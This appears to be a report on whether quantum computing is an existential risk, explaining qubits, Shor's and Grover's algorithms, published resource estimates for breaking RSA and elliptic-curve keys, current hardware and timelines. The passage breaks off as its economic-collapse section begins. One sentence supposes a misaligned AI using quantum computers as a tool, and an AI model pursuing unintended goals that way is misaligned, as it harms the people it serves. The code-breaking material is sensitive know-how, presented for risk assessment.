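# Does quantum computing pose an existential risk? The claimed mechanisms, compared with those of AI

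## What a quantum computer can do, and what counts as an existential risk

A quantum computer uses the quantum behavior of physical systems, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, to store and process information. It has no useful advantage over an ordinary computer on most tasks, but it could be enormously faster on a few, including the mathematical problems whose difficulty protects bank transfers, software updates and most other internet traffic. Engineers have built small, error-prone quantum computers, but none is yet large and reliable enough to break the codes in use.

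An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of potential from which humanity never recovers. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers have added quantum computers to the list, either as a separate danger or as something that worsens the others.

### How bad a disaster has to be

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by their scope (how many people they affect) and their intensity (how badly). An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom called the other global dangers "endurable". These include a major worldwide recession, a world war fought with conventional weapons, and a worldwide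 dark age that eventually ends. He also did not count a limited nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defined existential risks in nearly the same way, as risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would an unrecoverable global collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Philosophers still argue about the details. For example, Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asked whether the loss that matters is a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. The choice affects borderline cases, since a disaster that left recovery possible but unlikely would destroy much expected value.

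A global catastrophe does severe harm across the world, but humanity can recover from it. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, counted an event that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars as a global catastrophe, and ruled out one that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars. They deliberately left the range between vague. They also treated existential risks as the worst subset of global catastrophic risks, but this report keeps the two terms separate to make dangers easier to compare. History has many global catastrophes, including the Spanish flu and both world wars. Europe also recovered from the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and half of its people, by the figures Ord gave in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*.

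So a disaster that costs trillions can fall well short of existential. Ten trillion dollars is somewhat under a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. A financial crash wipes out claims on wealth and can ruin many millions of lives, but most farms, power stations and skilled people remain. The crash would be existential only if it set off something that permanently prevented recovery, such as an all-out nuclear war.

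A "risk factor" acts in this indirect way, by making another existential risk more likely or worse without itself ending humanity. In the same interview, Ord measures a risk factor by imagining that it vanished for the coming century and asking how far the total existential risk would fall. The main example is war between great powers. Ord guessed that eliminating any chance of it would reduce the total by about a tenth, mostly because countries at peace cooperate better and build fewer weapons.

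Ord added some warnings that matter for quantum computing. Almost anything important affects existential risk a little, so people can easily call whatever they already care about a risk factor. The size of a factor's effect also depends on the size of the risk it increases. Raising a risk of 1 in 10 by a tenth adds one percentage point, while raising a risk of 1 in 10,000 by a tenth adds a thousandth of a percentage point. A scenario that requires two unlikely events to happen together is usually very unlikely. Two independent 1-in-100 events coincide once in 10,000 times, so anyone proposing such a scenario needs to explain why the first event would make the second much more probable.

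### Qubits, interference and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum unit of information, can also be in a superposition of the two. Physicists describe a superposition with numbers called amplitudes, one for each possible result. Measuring the qubit always gives 0 or 1, and the chance of each is the square of the size of its amplitude. With amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1, the result is 0 in 36% of cases and 1 in 64%. Measurement destroys the superposition, leaving only the result.

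If that were all, a qubit would be an expensive coin. The difference is that an amplitude can be negative (or, more generally, a complex number), and a probability cannot. Two routes to the same result can therefore cancel out. This is interference, and a small calculation shows it. Take an operation that turns 0 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1, and turns 1 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. Start with 0, apply the operation once and measure: the result is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Now apply it twice before measuring. The amplitude for 1 is

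(1/√2 × 1/√2) + (1/√2 × −1/√2) = ½ − ½ = 0,

and the amplitude for 0 is ½ + ½ = 1. The result is 0 every time. Two fair coin tosses in a row could never undo each other like this.

A group of n qubits has one amplitude for every string of n zeros and ones, or 2ⁿ in total. For 300 qubits, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many popular accounts conclude from this that a quantum computer tries all the answers at once and picks out the right one.

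A quantum computer can try every possible key to a code at once, in the sense that it can put its qubits into an equal superposition of all the keys and run the test for a correct key once on the whole superposition. But measuring the qubits at that point gives only one key, chosen at random, and shows whether it works. With N possible keys, the chance of getting the right one is 1 in N, the same as for a blind guess. To do better, the algorithm must arrange interference before the measurement, so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up. For most problems, nobody knows a way to do this that helps very much.

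Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996, is the general method for searching a list that has no helpful structure. With four candidates, it can be followed by hand. Each candidate starts with an amplitude of ½. The test for the right answer flips the sign of that candidate's amplitude, to −½, and leaves the others alone. The average amplitude is now ¼. The next operation reflects every amplitude about this average, replacing a with 2 × ¼ − a. The three wrong candidates go from ½ to 0 and the right one goes from −½ to 1, so a measurement is certain to find it.

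Longer lists need more rounds. With N candidates, the right one starts with an amplitude of 1/√N, and each round adds about 2/√N at first, so it takes around 0.8 × √N rounds to bring the amplitude close to 1. For a million candidates that is about 785 rounds, while an ordinary search needs 500,000 checks on average. Theorists proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list in fewer than roughly √N steps, whereas a machine that really tried every answer at once would need only one step.

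### Error correction, and physical against logical qubits

Good quantum hardware makes an error in about one operation in 1,000, and a useful algorithm may need billions of operations. Ordinary computers guard against errors by keeping copies of data, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit to check for errors destroys its superposition.

Error correction gets round both obstacles by spreading the state of one qubit over several. In the simplest scheme, the amplitudes for 0 and 1 become the amplitudes for 000 and 111 across three qubits. The machine then measures only whether the first qubit matches the second and whether the second matches the third. If the first qubit has flipped, the first pair differs and the second pair matches, which identifies the qubit to flip back. These measurements give no information about the amplitudes, so the superposition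 survives. Practical codes also check for errors in the signs of the amplitudes, and repeat all the checks throughout the calculation.

Physical qubits are the error-prone hardware elements, and a logical qubit is the reliable qubit that many of them form together. News reports usually give the number of physical qubits in a machine, whereas an algorithm needs a certain number of logical ones. The gap between the two figures can be large, and it depends on the hardware's error rate. Extra physical qubits bring extra errors, so they help only when the error rate is below a threshold, which is about one error in 100 operations for the surface code, the scheme that engineers have studied most. Below the threshold, the protection improves quickly. By a standard rule of thumb, if the hardware makes one error in 1,000 operations, about 1,250 physical qubits can form a logical qubit that fails about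 once in 10¹⁴ rounds of checks. Newer codes can work with fewer physical qubits.

Some hardware already operates below the threshold, as Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*. Error correction still requires time as well as qubits. Each logical operation takes many rounds of checks, and testing a single candidate answer can take thousands of logical operations.

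### How large the speedups are

A quantum speedup describes how much more slowly a quantum computer's running time grows with the size of the problem than that of the best known ordinary method. Grover search has a quadratic speedup, because the ordinary running time grows as the square of the quantum one. With a cubic or quartic speedup, it grows as the third or fourth power. With an exponential speedup, the ordinary time multiplies with each step up in size, while the quantum time grows only as a fixed power of the size.

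A speedup does not guarantee that a quantum computer will be faster on a particular problem, because it may perform far fewer steps per second. Suppose that a set of ordinary computers makes 10¹⁴ checks a second (100,000 processors at a billion checks each) and a quantum computer makes 10⁴. The ordinary computers need N/10¹⁴ seconds to go through N candidates, and Grover search needs about √N/10⁴ seconds. The ordinary computers finish first if there are fewer than 10²⁰ candidates, the number at which both searches take a million seconds, or about 12 days.

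Using ten times as many ordinary processors would move the crossover to 10²² candidates, a search that would take nearly four months. Sharing a Grover search among ten quantum computers makes it only about three times faster. With a quartic speedup and the original speeds, the quantum computer would match the ordinary processors at around 2 × 10¹³ candidates, after a fifth of a second.

This is why Kammerlander and colleagues, 21 researchers from universities and from companies such as Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, left quadratic speedups out of the catalogue they published in October 2026. They judged that such speedups will often fail to make up for the overheads of early error-corrected machines. One of their borderline entries, on a puzzle called 8-SAT, supports this judgement. The solver must set n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving eight variables.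 On hard random puzzles, the running time of a leading ordinary method grows as 1.25ⁿ and that of a quantum method as 1.11ⁿ, which is only slightly better than a quadratic speedup. By one detailed estimate, the quantum computer would match the ordinary method's running time at 179 variables, where it would take about 15 hours and need roughly 74 million physical qubits.

The catalogue has only some two dozen entries, and they fall into a handful of families.

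| Family | Typical problem | Largest known speedup | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden patterns in algebra | Factoring large numbers; discrete logarithms | Exponential, or nearly so | Holds for the numbers that cryptography uses |
| Structured optimisation | Fitting a polynomial to as many constraints as possible | Exponential | The constraints need a special algebraic structure |
| Planted inference | Finding a weak signal in noisy data | Quartic | The signal must be neither too strong nor too weak |
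| Quantum simulation | Energies and behaviour of molecules and materials | Exponential | A good starting state, and no fast ordinary method |
| Linear algebra | Very large systems of equations | Exponential | Fast loading of the data; only summary answers |

The list also includes a problem from the mathematics of knots. It does not include chess, weather records, customer databases or nearly everything else people use computers for, because a large speedup depends on mathematical structure that most practical problems lack.

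The last column of the table matters as much as the third. A quantum computer can solve a system of equations exponentially faster only if it can also load the numbers quickly, and for ordinary data the loading alone can take long enough to cancel the speedup. Many researchers have the highest hopes for quantum simulation, using a quantum computer to calculate how molecules or materials behave. But Kammerlander and colleagues found only one problem in that family for which anyone has specified a whole class of concrete cases that look hard for ordinary computers. Quantum speedups can also shrink as algorithms for ordinary computers improve. One recent improvement reduced a quartic speedup in the catalogue to a quadratic one for some versions of the problem.

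Factoring and discrete logarithms are exceptions to nearly all of this. Their inputs are short, their answers are easy to check, and the speedup applies to practically every case a code-breaker would care about. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers cannot factor quickly, but decades of effort have not produced a fast method.

### Which kinds of cryptography are at stake

Symmetric cryptography is the older and simpler kind. Both parties already hold the same secret key, which they use to scramble and unscramble messages. The standard example is AES, with keys of 128 or 256 bits. The practical weakness of symmetric cryptography is that two strangers on the internet don't already share a secret.

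Public-key cryptography solves that problem. Each person has a public key and a private key, and only the private key can decrypt what the public key encrypts. RSA is the classic system. In an example with tiny numbers, the owner of the keys chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send the message 4, a stranger calculates 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The stranger sends 31. The owner uses the two primes to calculate a private exponent, 7, which works because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Raising 31 to the 7th power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can also find the 7. Real RSA keys are safe only because the number to be factored is hundreds of digits long.

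A digital signature uses the same two exponents in reverse order. The owner applies the private exponent to the message 4 and gets 16. Anyone can then apply the public exponent to 16, get back 4, and conclude that the holder of the private key signed it. Phones check signatures of this general kind before installing an update, and browsers check them to confirm a website's identity. A forger with the private key could therefore pass off malicious software as genuine, a different harm from reading secret messages.

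Other public-key systems rely on discrete logarithms. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, both parties start from a public number g. One picks a secret a and publishes gᵃ, the other picks a secret b and publishes gᵇ, and each can then calculate the shared key, gᵃᵇ. (All the arithmetic uses remainders, as in RSA.) An eavesdropper sees g, gᵃ and gᵇ, and would have to work back from gᵃ to a. Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same with points on a curve in place of ordinary numbers, and can use much shorter keys. A typical secure connection uses public-key methods to check identities and agree on a key, then a symmetric cipher to encrypt the messages.

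Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor devised in 1994, solves both factoring and discrete logarithms by finding a hidden repeating pattern. It breaks RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, signatures included. Longer keys offer little protection. The largest number of the RSA type that anyone has publicly factored with the best ordinary method has 829 bits, and the work took about 2,700 years of processor time, according to Kammerlander and colleagues. The running time of that method grows roughly as

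exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where N is the number to be factored. Going from 829 bits to 2,048, a common size for RSA keys, makes the task some 200 billion times harder by this formula. The running time of Shor's algorithm, in its simplest form, grows with about the cube of the number of bits, so the same step makes its task only about 15 times harder.

Symmetric ciphers lack the pattern that Shor's algorithm exploits, so the general threat to them is Grover search for the key. In principle, this halves the effective key length. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and Grover search needs about 2⁶⁴ steps to find the right one. But at the earlier example's rate of 10⁴ checks a second, that would take 58 million years, and cutting the time to one year would take more than 10¹⁵ quantum computers. Moving to 256-bit keys puts the search out of reach altogether. Public-key systems,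 however, need to be replaced. Cryptographers have designed replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems chosen to resist quantum attack.

### The claimed paths to catastrophe

Writers have proposed several ways quantum computers could contribute to existential risk. A quantum computer large and reliable enough to break the RSA or elliptic-curve keys in use could arrive before the world has changed its encryption, and bring down the financial system and other vital services. A new quantum algorithm could also break post-quantum cryptography, leaving no safe replacement ready. Broken military codes, or quantum technology that locates submarines, could threaten a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked, and so make nuclear war more likely. Quantum simulation could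 speed up dangerous science, such as research on deadlier viruses, as Schiffer argued in *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (2022). Quantum computers could also make AI more powerful, or become a tool for a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

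## The designs for a machine that breaks RSA and elliptic-curve keys

Several of these paths begin with a quantum computer that can run Shor's algorithm on keys in use today. Engineers have published designs for such a machine, with estimates of the number of qubits and the running time. In 2009 the estimate for a common size of RSA key was 6.5 billion physical qubits. The smallest figure published in 2026 is around 10,000, although that design attacks an elliptic-curve key and would take far longer than most of the others.

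### Shor's algorithm, worked on 15

Shor's algorithm finds the length of a repeating pattern, and ordinary arithmetic then turns that length into factors. To factor a number N, the procedure starts with a random smaller number g that shares no factor with N. (If g does share one, that is already a factor of N.) Dividing each of the powers g, g², g³ and so on by N gives a sequence of remainders that eventually reaches 1 and then repeats. The length of this cycle is the period, r.

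With N = 15 and g = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on, so r = 4. This means that 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. Because 4 is even, it also splits into two parts:

7⁴ − 1 = (7² − 1) × (7² + 1) = 48 × 50.

The product of 48 and 50 is a multiple of 15, but neither number is, so each must share a factor with 15. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5. An ordinary computer can find such common divisors almost instantly, even for very long numbers.

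Some choices of g fail. The powers of 14 have a period of 2, but 14 + 1 is 15 itself, which doesn't reveal the factors of 15. Choices with an odd period fail too. But at least half of the possible choices work for an RSA number, as *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) explains, so a few attempts are nearly always enough.

The difficult step is finding the period, r. For a real RSA key, r can be hundreds of digits long, so no ordinary computer could step through the powers until they repeat. A quantum computer uses interference to find r.

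For N = 15, four qubits can hold an equal superposition of the exponents 0 to 15, each with an amplitude of ¼. The machine calculates the remainder when 7ˣ is divided by 15 for every exponent x, and writes it into a second group of qubits. Suppose it measures the second group and gets 4. The first group is then left with only the exponents that give a remainder of 4, namely 2, 6, 10 and 14, each with an amplitude of ½. These are four apart, which is the period. But measuring the first group now would give just one of the four at random, and the next run might leave a different set, such as 3, 7, 11 and 15.

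The machine instead applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which produces a new number, c, also between 0 and 15. Each surviving exponent, x, contributes to the amplitude of each possible c. Each contribution can be pictured as an arrow of length ⅛, turned through x × c/16 of a full circle. For c = 4, the four arrows turn through ½, 1½, 2½ and 3½ circles, so they all point the same way and add up to a length of ½. The probability is the square of that length, ¼. For c = 1, the arrows turn through ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞ of a circle, so they point in four evenly spaced directions and cancel. The arrows cancel for every c except 0, 4, 8 and 12, each of which has a probability of ¼.

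The operator divides the result by 16 and reads the period from the fraction's denominator. Results of 4 and 12 give ¼ and ¾, which both have the right denominator, 4. A result of 8 gives ½, which suggests a period of 2, but the operator can quickly rule this out because 7² does not leave a remainder of 1. A result of 0 gives no information. Half of the runs therefore succeed, and the operator repeats the others.

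The example is unusually tidy because 4 divides 16 exactly. For N = 21 and g = 2, the remainders repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, so the period is 6, which doesn't divide any power of two. The usual remedy is a range of exponents at least as large as N². Since N² is 441, nine qubits are enough, because they hold 512 values. One of the peaks then lies at 512/6, or 85⅓, and the machine is likely to return 85. The fraction closest to 85/512 with a denominator below 21 is 1/6, so r = 6. Then 2³ − 1 = 7, which shares the factor 7 with 21, and 2³ + 1 = 9, which shares the factor 3.

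The same method works on elliptic curves. The public key is a point Q, reached by adding a public starting point P to itself m times, and m is the private key. The machine calculates k × P + l × Q for a superposition of values of k and l. Since Q is m × P, the sum stays the same whenever k rises by m and l falls by 1. Interference reveals this pattern, which gives the private key m.

### From 20 million qubits to under a million

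Almost all of the computation in a real attack is arithmetic on the superposition. Designers measure it by counting Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1. Addition and multiplication are built from these gates, which take a lot of time and many physical qubits to perform on error-corrected qubits.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) collected earlier estimates of the qubits and time needed to break RSA with a 2,048-bit key (RSA-2048). A 2009 design needed 6.5 billion qubits and 410 days. A 2012 design needed a billion qubits and about a day, and one from early 2019 needed 170 million qubits and a day. Gidney and Ekerå reduced this to 20 million qubits and eight hours. They replaced many multiplications with lookups in tables calculated beforehand, and split long additions into pieces that the machine could work on in parallel.

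They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected only to its nearest neighbours, with one error in 1,000 operations. They also assumed that a round of error checks takes a microsecond and that the ordinary control electronics take 10 microseconds to react to a measurement.

Six years later, Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) kept all of these assumptions and cut the number of qubits by a factor of 20, with a run time of under a week. Part of the saving came from a method that three French researchers published in 2024. It does the arithmetic separately with many small primes and keeps only the leading digits of the final total, so the machine never has to hold a whole 2,048-bit number. Their version needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which Gidney reduced to 6.5 billion.

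Gidney's design uses 897,864 physical qubits. At the busiest moment, 1,280 logical qubits hold the exponent. They are mostly idle, so Gidney packs them into dense storage that uses 430 physical qubits for each. Another 131 logical qubits are in active use and take 1,352 physical qubits each. An area for the calculations themselves adds about 170,000 physical qubits. One run takes about 12 hours, and the attack needs around nine runs, so it lasts five days.

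During each run, up to 1,600 logical qubits go through a million rounds of checks a second for 12 hours, which gives about 7 × 10¹³ chances for a logical qubit to fail. Gidney therefore aims for a failure rate of one in 10¹⁵ per logical qubit per round. At that rate, 93% of runs finish without a logical error.

Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions. The smaller designs for RSA that followed in 2026 changed those assumptions.

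### The designs of 2026

*The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a design that would break RSA-2048 in about a month with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. It assumes the same error rate and speed as the earlier designs but uses different error-correcting codes, which store many logical qubits together in one block. These codes need connections between qubits that are not neighbours.

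Elliptic-curve keys are shorter than RSA keys, so a quantum computer needs less arithmetic to break them. In March, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google and elsewhere (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that breaking a 256-bit key would take either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. On a superconducting grid like Gidney's, the attack would take fewer than half a million physical qubits and 18 to 23 minutes. Half of the calculation does not depend on the victim's key, so a machine that did that half in advance could finish the rest in 9 to 12 minutes.

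The same month, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) described a machine made of single atoms held by laser beams. The lasers can move atoms during a calculation, so distant atoms can interact. This suits codes that pack logical qubits densely, and the main memory holds about 30 logical qubits for every 100 physical ones. But moving and reading atoms is slow. The design assumes that a round of checks takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than on superconducting chips, and a recent experiment needed several milliseconds.

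With 26,000 atoms, the machine would break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in about 10 days (the abstract gives "just a few days"). The smallest versions, with around 10,000 atoms, would need about a hundred times longer, or roughly three years. Breaking an RSA-2048 key would take 97 days with 102,000 atoms.

Pappalardo and colleagues, mostly at the French company Alice & Bob, published the cat-qubit design in October. Qubits are prone to bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the sign of an amplitude. A cat qubit stores its state in an electromagnetic field inside a superconducting circuit. Adding energy to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer and phase flips only proportionally more common, so the error-correcting code can mainly target phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits. With 22,593 cat qubits, the design would break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days.

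That figure assumes no bit flips during the calculation, which in practice means a qubit would go about 100 years between flips, far longer than experimenters have measured. If the interval were about an hour, the machine would need an extra layer of protection and about 45,000 cat qubits.

### Why the qubit counts do not form a ranking

| Design | Key | Physical qubits | Time per key | One round of checks | Main hardware requirement |
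|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 1 microsecond | A very large grid |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 1 microsecond | A large grid and dense storage |
| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 1 microsecond | Connections beyond nearest neighbours |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | 1 microsecond | A large grid and dense storage |
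| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | About 10 days | 1 millisecond | Fast, precise control of many atoms |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | 1 millisecond | Fast, precise control of many atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 1 microsecond | Almost no bit flips |

A design can often use fewer qubits by taking longer, so qubits multiplied by days is a fairer measure of the total work. Gidney and Ekerå's design, with 20 million qubits running for eight hours, takes around 6 million qubit-days, and Gidney's later design takes about 4.5 million. Most of the twentyfold drop in qubits therefore came from running the machine for longer. The drop still matters a great deal, because an attacker who cannot build 20 million qubits may be able to build one million and wait longer for the result.

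The type of hardware can change a figure just as much. Webster and colleagues also calculated what their design would need with the slow rounds typical of atoms and ions. To finish in a month, it would need 2.7 million qubits with one error in 10,000 operations, or 9.5 million with one in 1,000. The headline figure of 100,000 therefore applies only to fast hardware, where the connections are hardest to make. Babbush and colleagues point out that each superconducting qubit would have to connect to ten others. They also note that the codes lack thorough simulations and efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred. They think 500,000 qubits on a simple grid would probably be easier to build than 100,000 with such connections.

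The time per key also limits how much damage one machine could do. Running continuously for a year, Gidney's design would break about 70 RSA keys, and the 102,000-atom machine would break fewer than four. Google's design would break more than 20,000 elliptic-curve keys in the same time. None of them could break every key at once, but a single key that signs software for millions of devices could be worth more to an attacker than thousands of personal keys.

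### The machines of late 2026

The leading processors have roughly a hundred qubits. Google's Willow has 105 superconducting qubits and IBM's ibm_boston has 156, while Quantinuum's Helios uses 98 ions (charged atoms) as qubits. According to Cain and colleagues, experimenters have trapped 6,100 neutral atoms in one array, but without computing on them. The largest error-corrected calculations with neutral atoms used up to about 500 of them.

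In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) measured how long Willow, ibm_boston and Helios can compute before errors spoil the result. They ran random circuits of growing size on each machine and recorded the largest that it could execute with a quality of at least 61%. They excluded circuits narrow or short enough for an ordinary computer to imitate easily. Willow reached 216 operations, ibm_boston 204, and Helios 1,504. Breaking RSA-2048 would require about 250 million on the same scale, around 170,000 times as many as Helios reached.

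The superconducting machines were much faster, however. Willow performed 20 million of these operations a second, compared with about 300 for Helios. Breaking RSA-2048 in five days would require about 5,700 a second. The gap in reliability is much larger than the gap in speed.

The scores of Quantinuum's machines have doubled about every 1.4 years and those of IBM's about every 2.1 years. If these trends continued, the scores would reach the level needed to break RSA-2048 between 2050 and 2070. Proctor and colleagues use this extrapolation to argue for error correction, not as a forecast. They expect progress on uncorrected qubits to level off because the hardware's error rate limits the length of a calculation. A working error-corrected machine could score above this trend.

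Error correction has produced logical qubits that are better than physical ones but nowhere near good enough for code-breaking. Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues stored two logical qubits in a block of 20 data qubits on Helios (*Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, 2026). Each failed about once in 22,000 rounds of checks. Operations on the pair had an error rate of about 1 in 3,600, compared with 1 in 830 for the bare hardware. Gidney's design tolerates only one failure in 10¹⁵ rounds, a rate 10 orders of magnitude lower than the stored qubits achieved. In November, Helios set a record with a failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000 (Hughes, *A new record in quantum error correction*, 2026).

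A surface-code memory made of 101 physical qubits on a superconducting chip failed about once in 700 rounds, according to *Quantum Technologies* (2026). Each step up in the size of the code cut the failure rate by a factor of 2.14. If that factor held, reaching one failure in 10¹⁵ rounds would take 37 more steps and about 13,000 physical qubits for every logical qubit, ten times as many as Gidney allows. More accurate qubits would cut the failure rate by a larger factor at each step, so fewer would be needed.

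Counts of logical qubits can mislead too. In September, the company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but its code could only detect errors, not correct them (Ivezic 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). The usual response to a detected error is to discard the run and start again. This works for short calculations, but practically every run of a calculation with billions of operations would contain an error.

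IBM and the University of Chicago announced a larger calculation in November, which used 70 logical qubits and took 15 minutes (Rojas, 2026, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*). The encoding reduced errors to about a tenth of the physical rate over 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, the resource-intensive operations from which Toffoli gates are built. A single run of Gidney's attack needs around 2.8 billion T gates, or 6 million times as many. Ordinary computers have also matched at least one similar experiment. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) describes 70-qubit runs that keep only the attempts in which no check finds an error, and notes that researchers soon calculated the exact probabilities for one of them on ordinary hardware.

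Addition is a more direct test of code-breaking ability because it makes up much of Shor's algorithm. *Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition on a trapped-ion quantum computer* (2026) reports error-corrected addition on Helios. The error-corrected version beat the uncorrected one only at the three smallest sizes, and only with an extra check on the results. Gidney's attack repeats additions of up to 33 qubits an enormous number of times.

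### When such a machine might arrive

Surveys of experts give earlier dates than the hardware trend. In the Global Risk Institute's 2024 survey, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani asked 32 specialists how likely it was that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 in 24 hours would exist within various periods, from 5 to 30 years. The respondents chose from ranges of probability. For ten years, the average was 19% using the bottom of each range and 34% using the top.

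The survey's wording excludes a machine that takes five days, as in Gidney's later design, and one that breaks only elliptic-curve keys. The experts also answered before the estimates fell below a million qubits. Both points suggest that the survey understates the chance of some useful code-breaking machine within the decade. But many people who know enough to take part work on quantum computers, and may be too optimistic about their own field.

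Official dates are deadlines for replacing vulnerable cryptography, not predictions of when a quantum computer will break it. In a 2024 draft, NIST, the US standards agency, proposed discouraging its use after 2030 and forbidding it after 2035. Gidney did not expect a large enough machine by 2030 but endorsed both dates, explaining, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

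An older forecast shows how hard this is to predict. In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel extrapolated the number and accuracy of superconducting qubits. They gave less than a 5% chance that anyone would demonstrate basic error-corrected computation on such hardware before 2026, and less than a 5% chance that a machine able to factor RSA-2048 would exist before 2039.

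The nearer forecast held up fairly well. By the end of 2025, Google had shown that a larger error-correcting code could protect a stored qubit better than a smaller one, but storing a qubit is much easier than running a long calculation on many of them. The 2039 forecast now looks less reliable. When Sevilla and Riedel wrote, the best design needed 20 million qubits, and the requirement has since fallen to about 1 million on the same assumed hardware. Their forecast also covered only superconducting machines, and machines that use ions or neutral atoms have become serious competitors. Extrapolating from hardware misses improvements in algorithms and error-correcting codes, which have advanced at least as quickly. Researchers have recently begun to use AI to search for better codes.

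A probability of less than 5% for a code-breaking quantum computer before 2039 therefore seems too low. But the machines of 2026 fall so far short of what is needed that building one within two or three years would take several breakthroughs.

### Whether the first machine could stay secret

Babbush and colleagues doubt that there would be a clear warning before a code-breaking machine arrived. They argue that progress comes in jumps, as engineers overcome obstacles such as linking modules, and that machines may never break gradually larger keys along the way. A team that had solved all its scaling problems before it could break even a 32-bit elliptic-curve key might need little more time to break a 256-bit one. They also expect companies to publish less as their machines become commercially valuable. Latecomers could catch up quickly, perhaps with stolen designs. The first public sign of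 a code-breaking machine might be a theft of cryptocurrency.

Google has already begun to withhold some details. Babbush and colleagues published the computing resources their elliptic-curve attack would need, but not the circuits. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing why. Their proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size that performs the main step of the attack correctly on 9,000 random test inputs.

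Secrecy of this kind may not last. Luo, Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua and Peking universities soon published a complete circuit in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026). It uses 1,333 logical qubits, close to the figure for Google's hidden circuit, but is much slower. The leading term of their formula gives about 16 billion Toffoli gates, some 180 times as many as Google's 90 million.

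Governments have a motive to hide a working machine, because its targets would change their codes if they knew about it. Britain, for example, read German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine during the Second World War and kept this from the public until the 1970s.

But breaking Enigma took far less equipment than building a quantum computer would. A secret project would have to build and run at least tens of thousands of high-quality qubits, while the best public machines compute with a few hundred at most. It would need specialised refrigerators or lasers, and it would have to hire physicists and engineers from a small community where people notice when colleagues stop publishing. It would also have to outpace more than a dozen companies that are trying several kinds of hardware and have good reason to announce their successes to investors.

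Pappalardo and colleagues propose solving a 512-bit version of the ordinary discrete logarithm problem as a public milestone, which could give some warning before a quantum computer can break RSA. Existing computers can already solve this problem, but a quantum computer would need every component of a full attack on RSA to do so. Their design would take 21 minutes with 6,656 cat qubits. That is nearly a third of the qubits needed for RSA-2048, so the warning might be short. There would also be no warning from this test unless the leading team chose to attempt it publicly.

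A government laboratory that secretly leads the whole field by a decade seems unlikely. A well-known programme that publishes its progress up to tens of thousands of good qubits and then stops publishing is more plausible. Outsiders would know that a code-breaking machine was close, but could be wrong about the date by months or even a few years. The owner would also have to use the machine sparingly to keep it secret, because a wave of otherwise unexplained forged signatures would reveal it.

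## The scenario of sudden code-breaking and economic collapse

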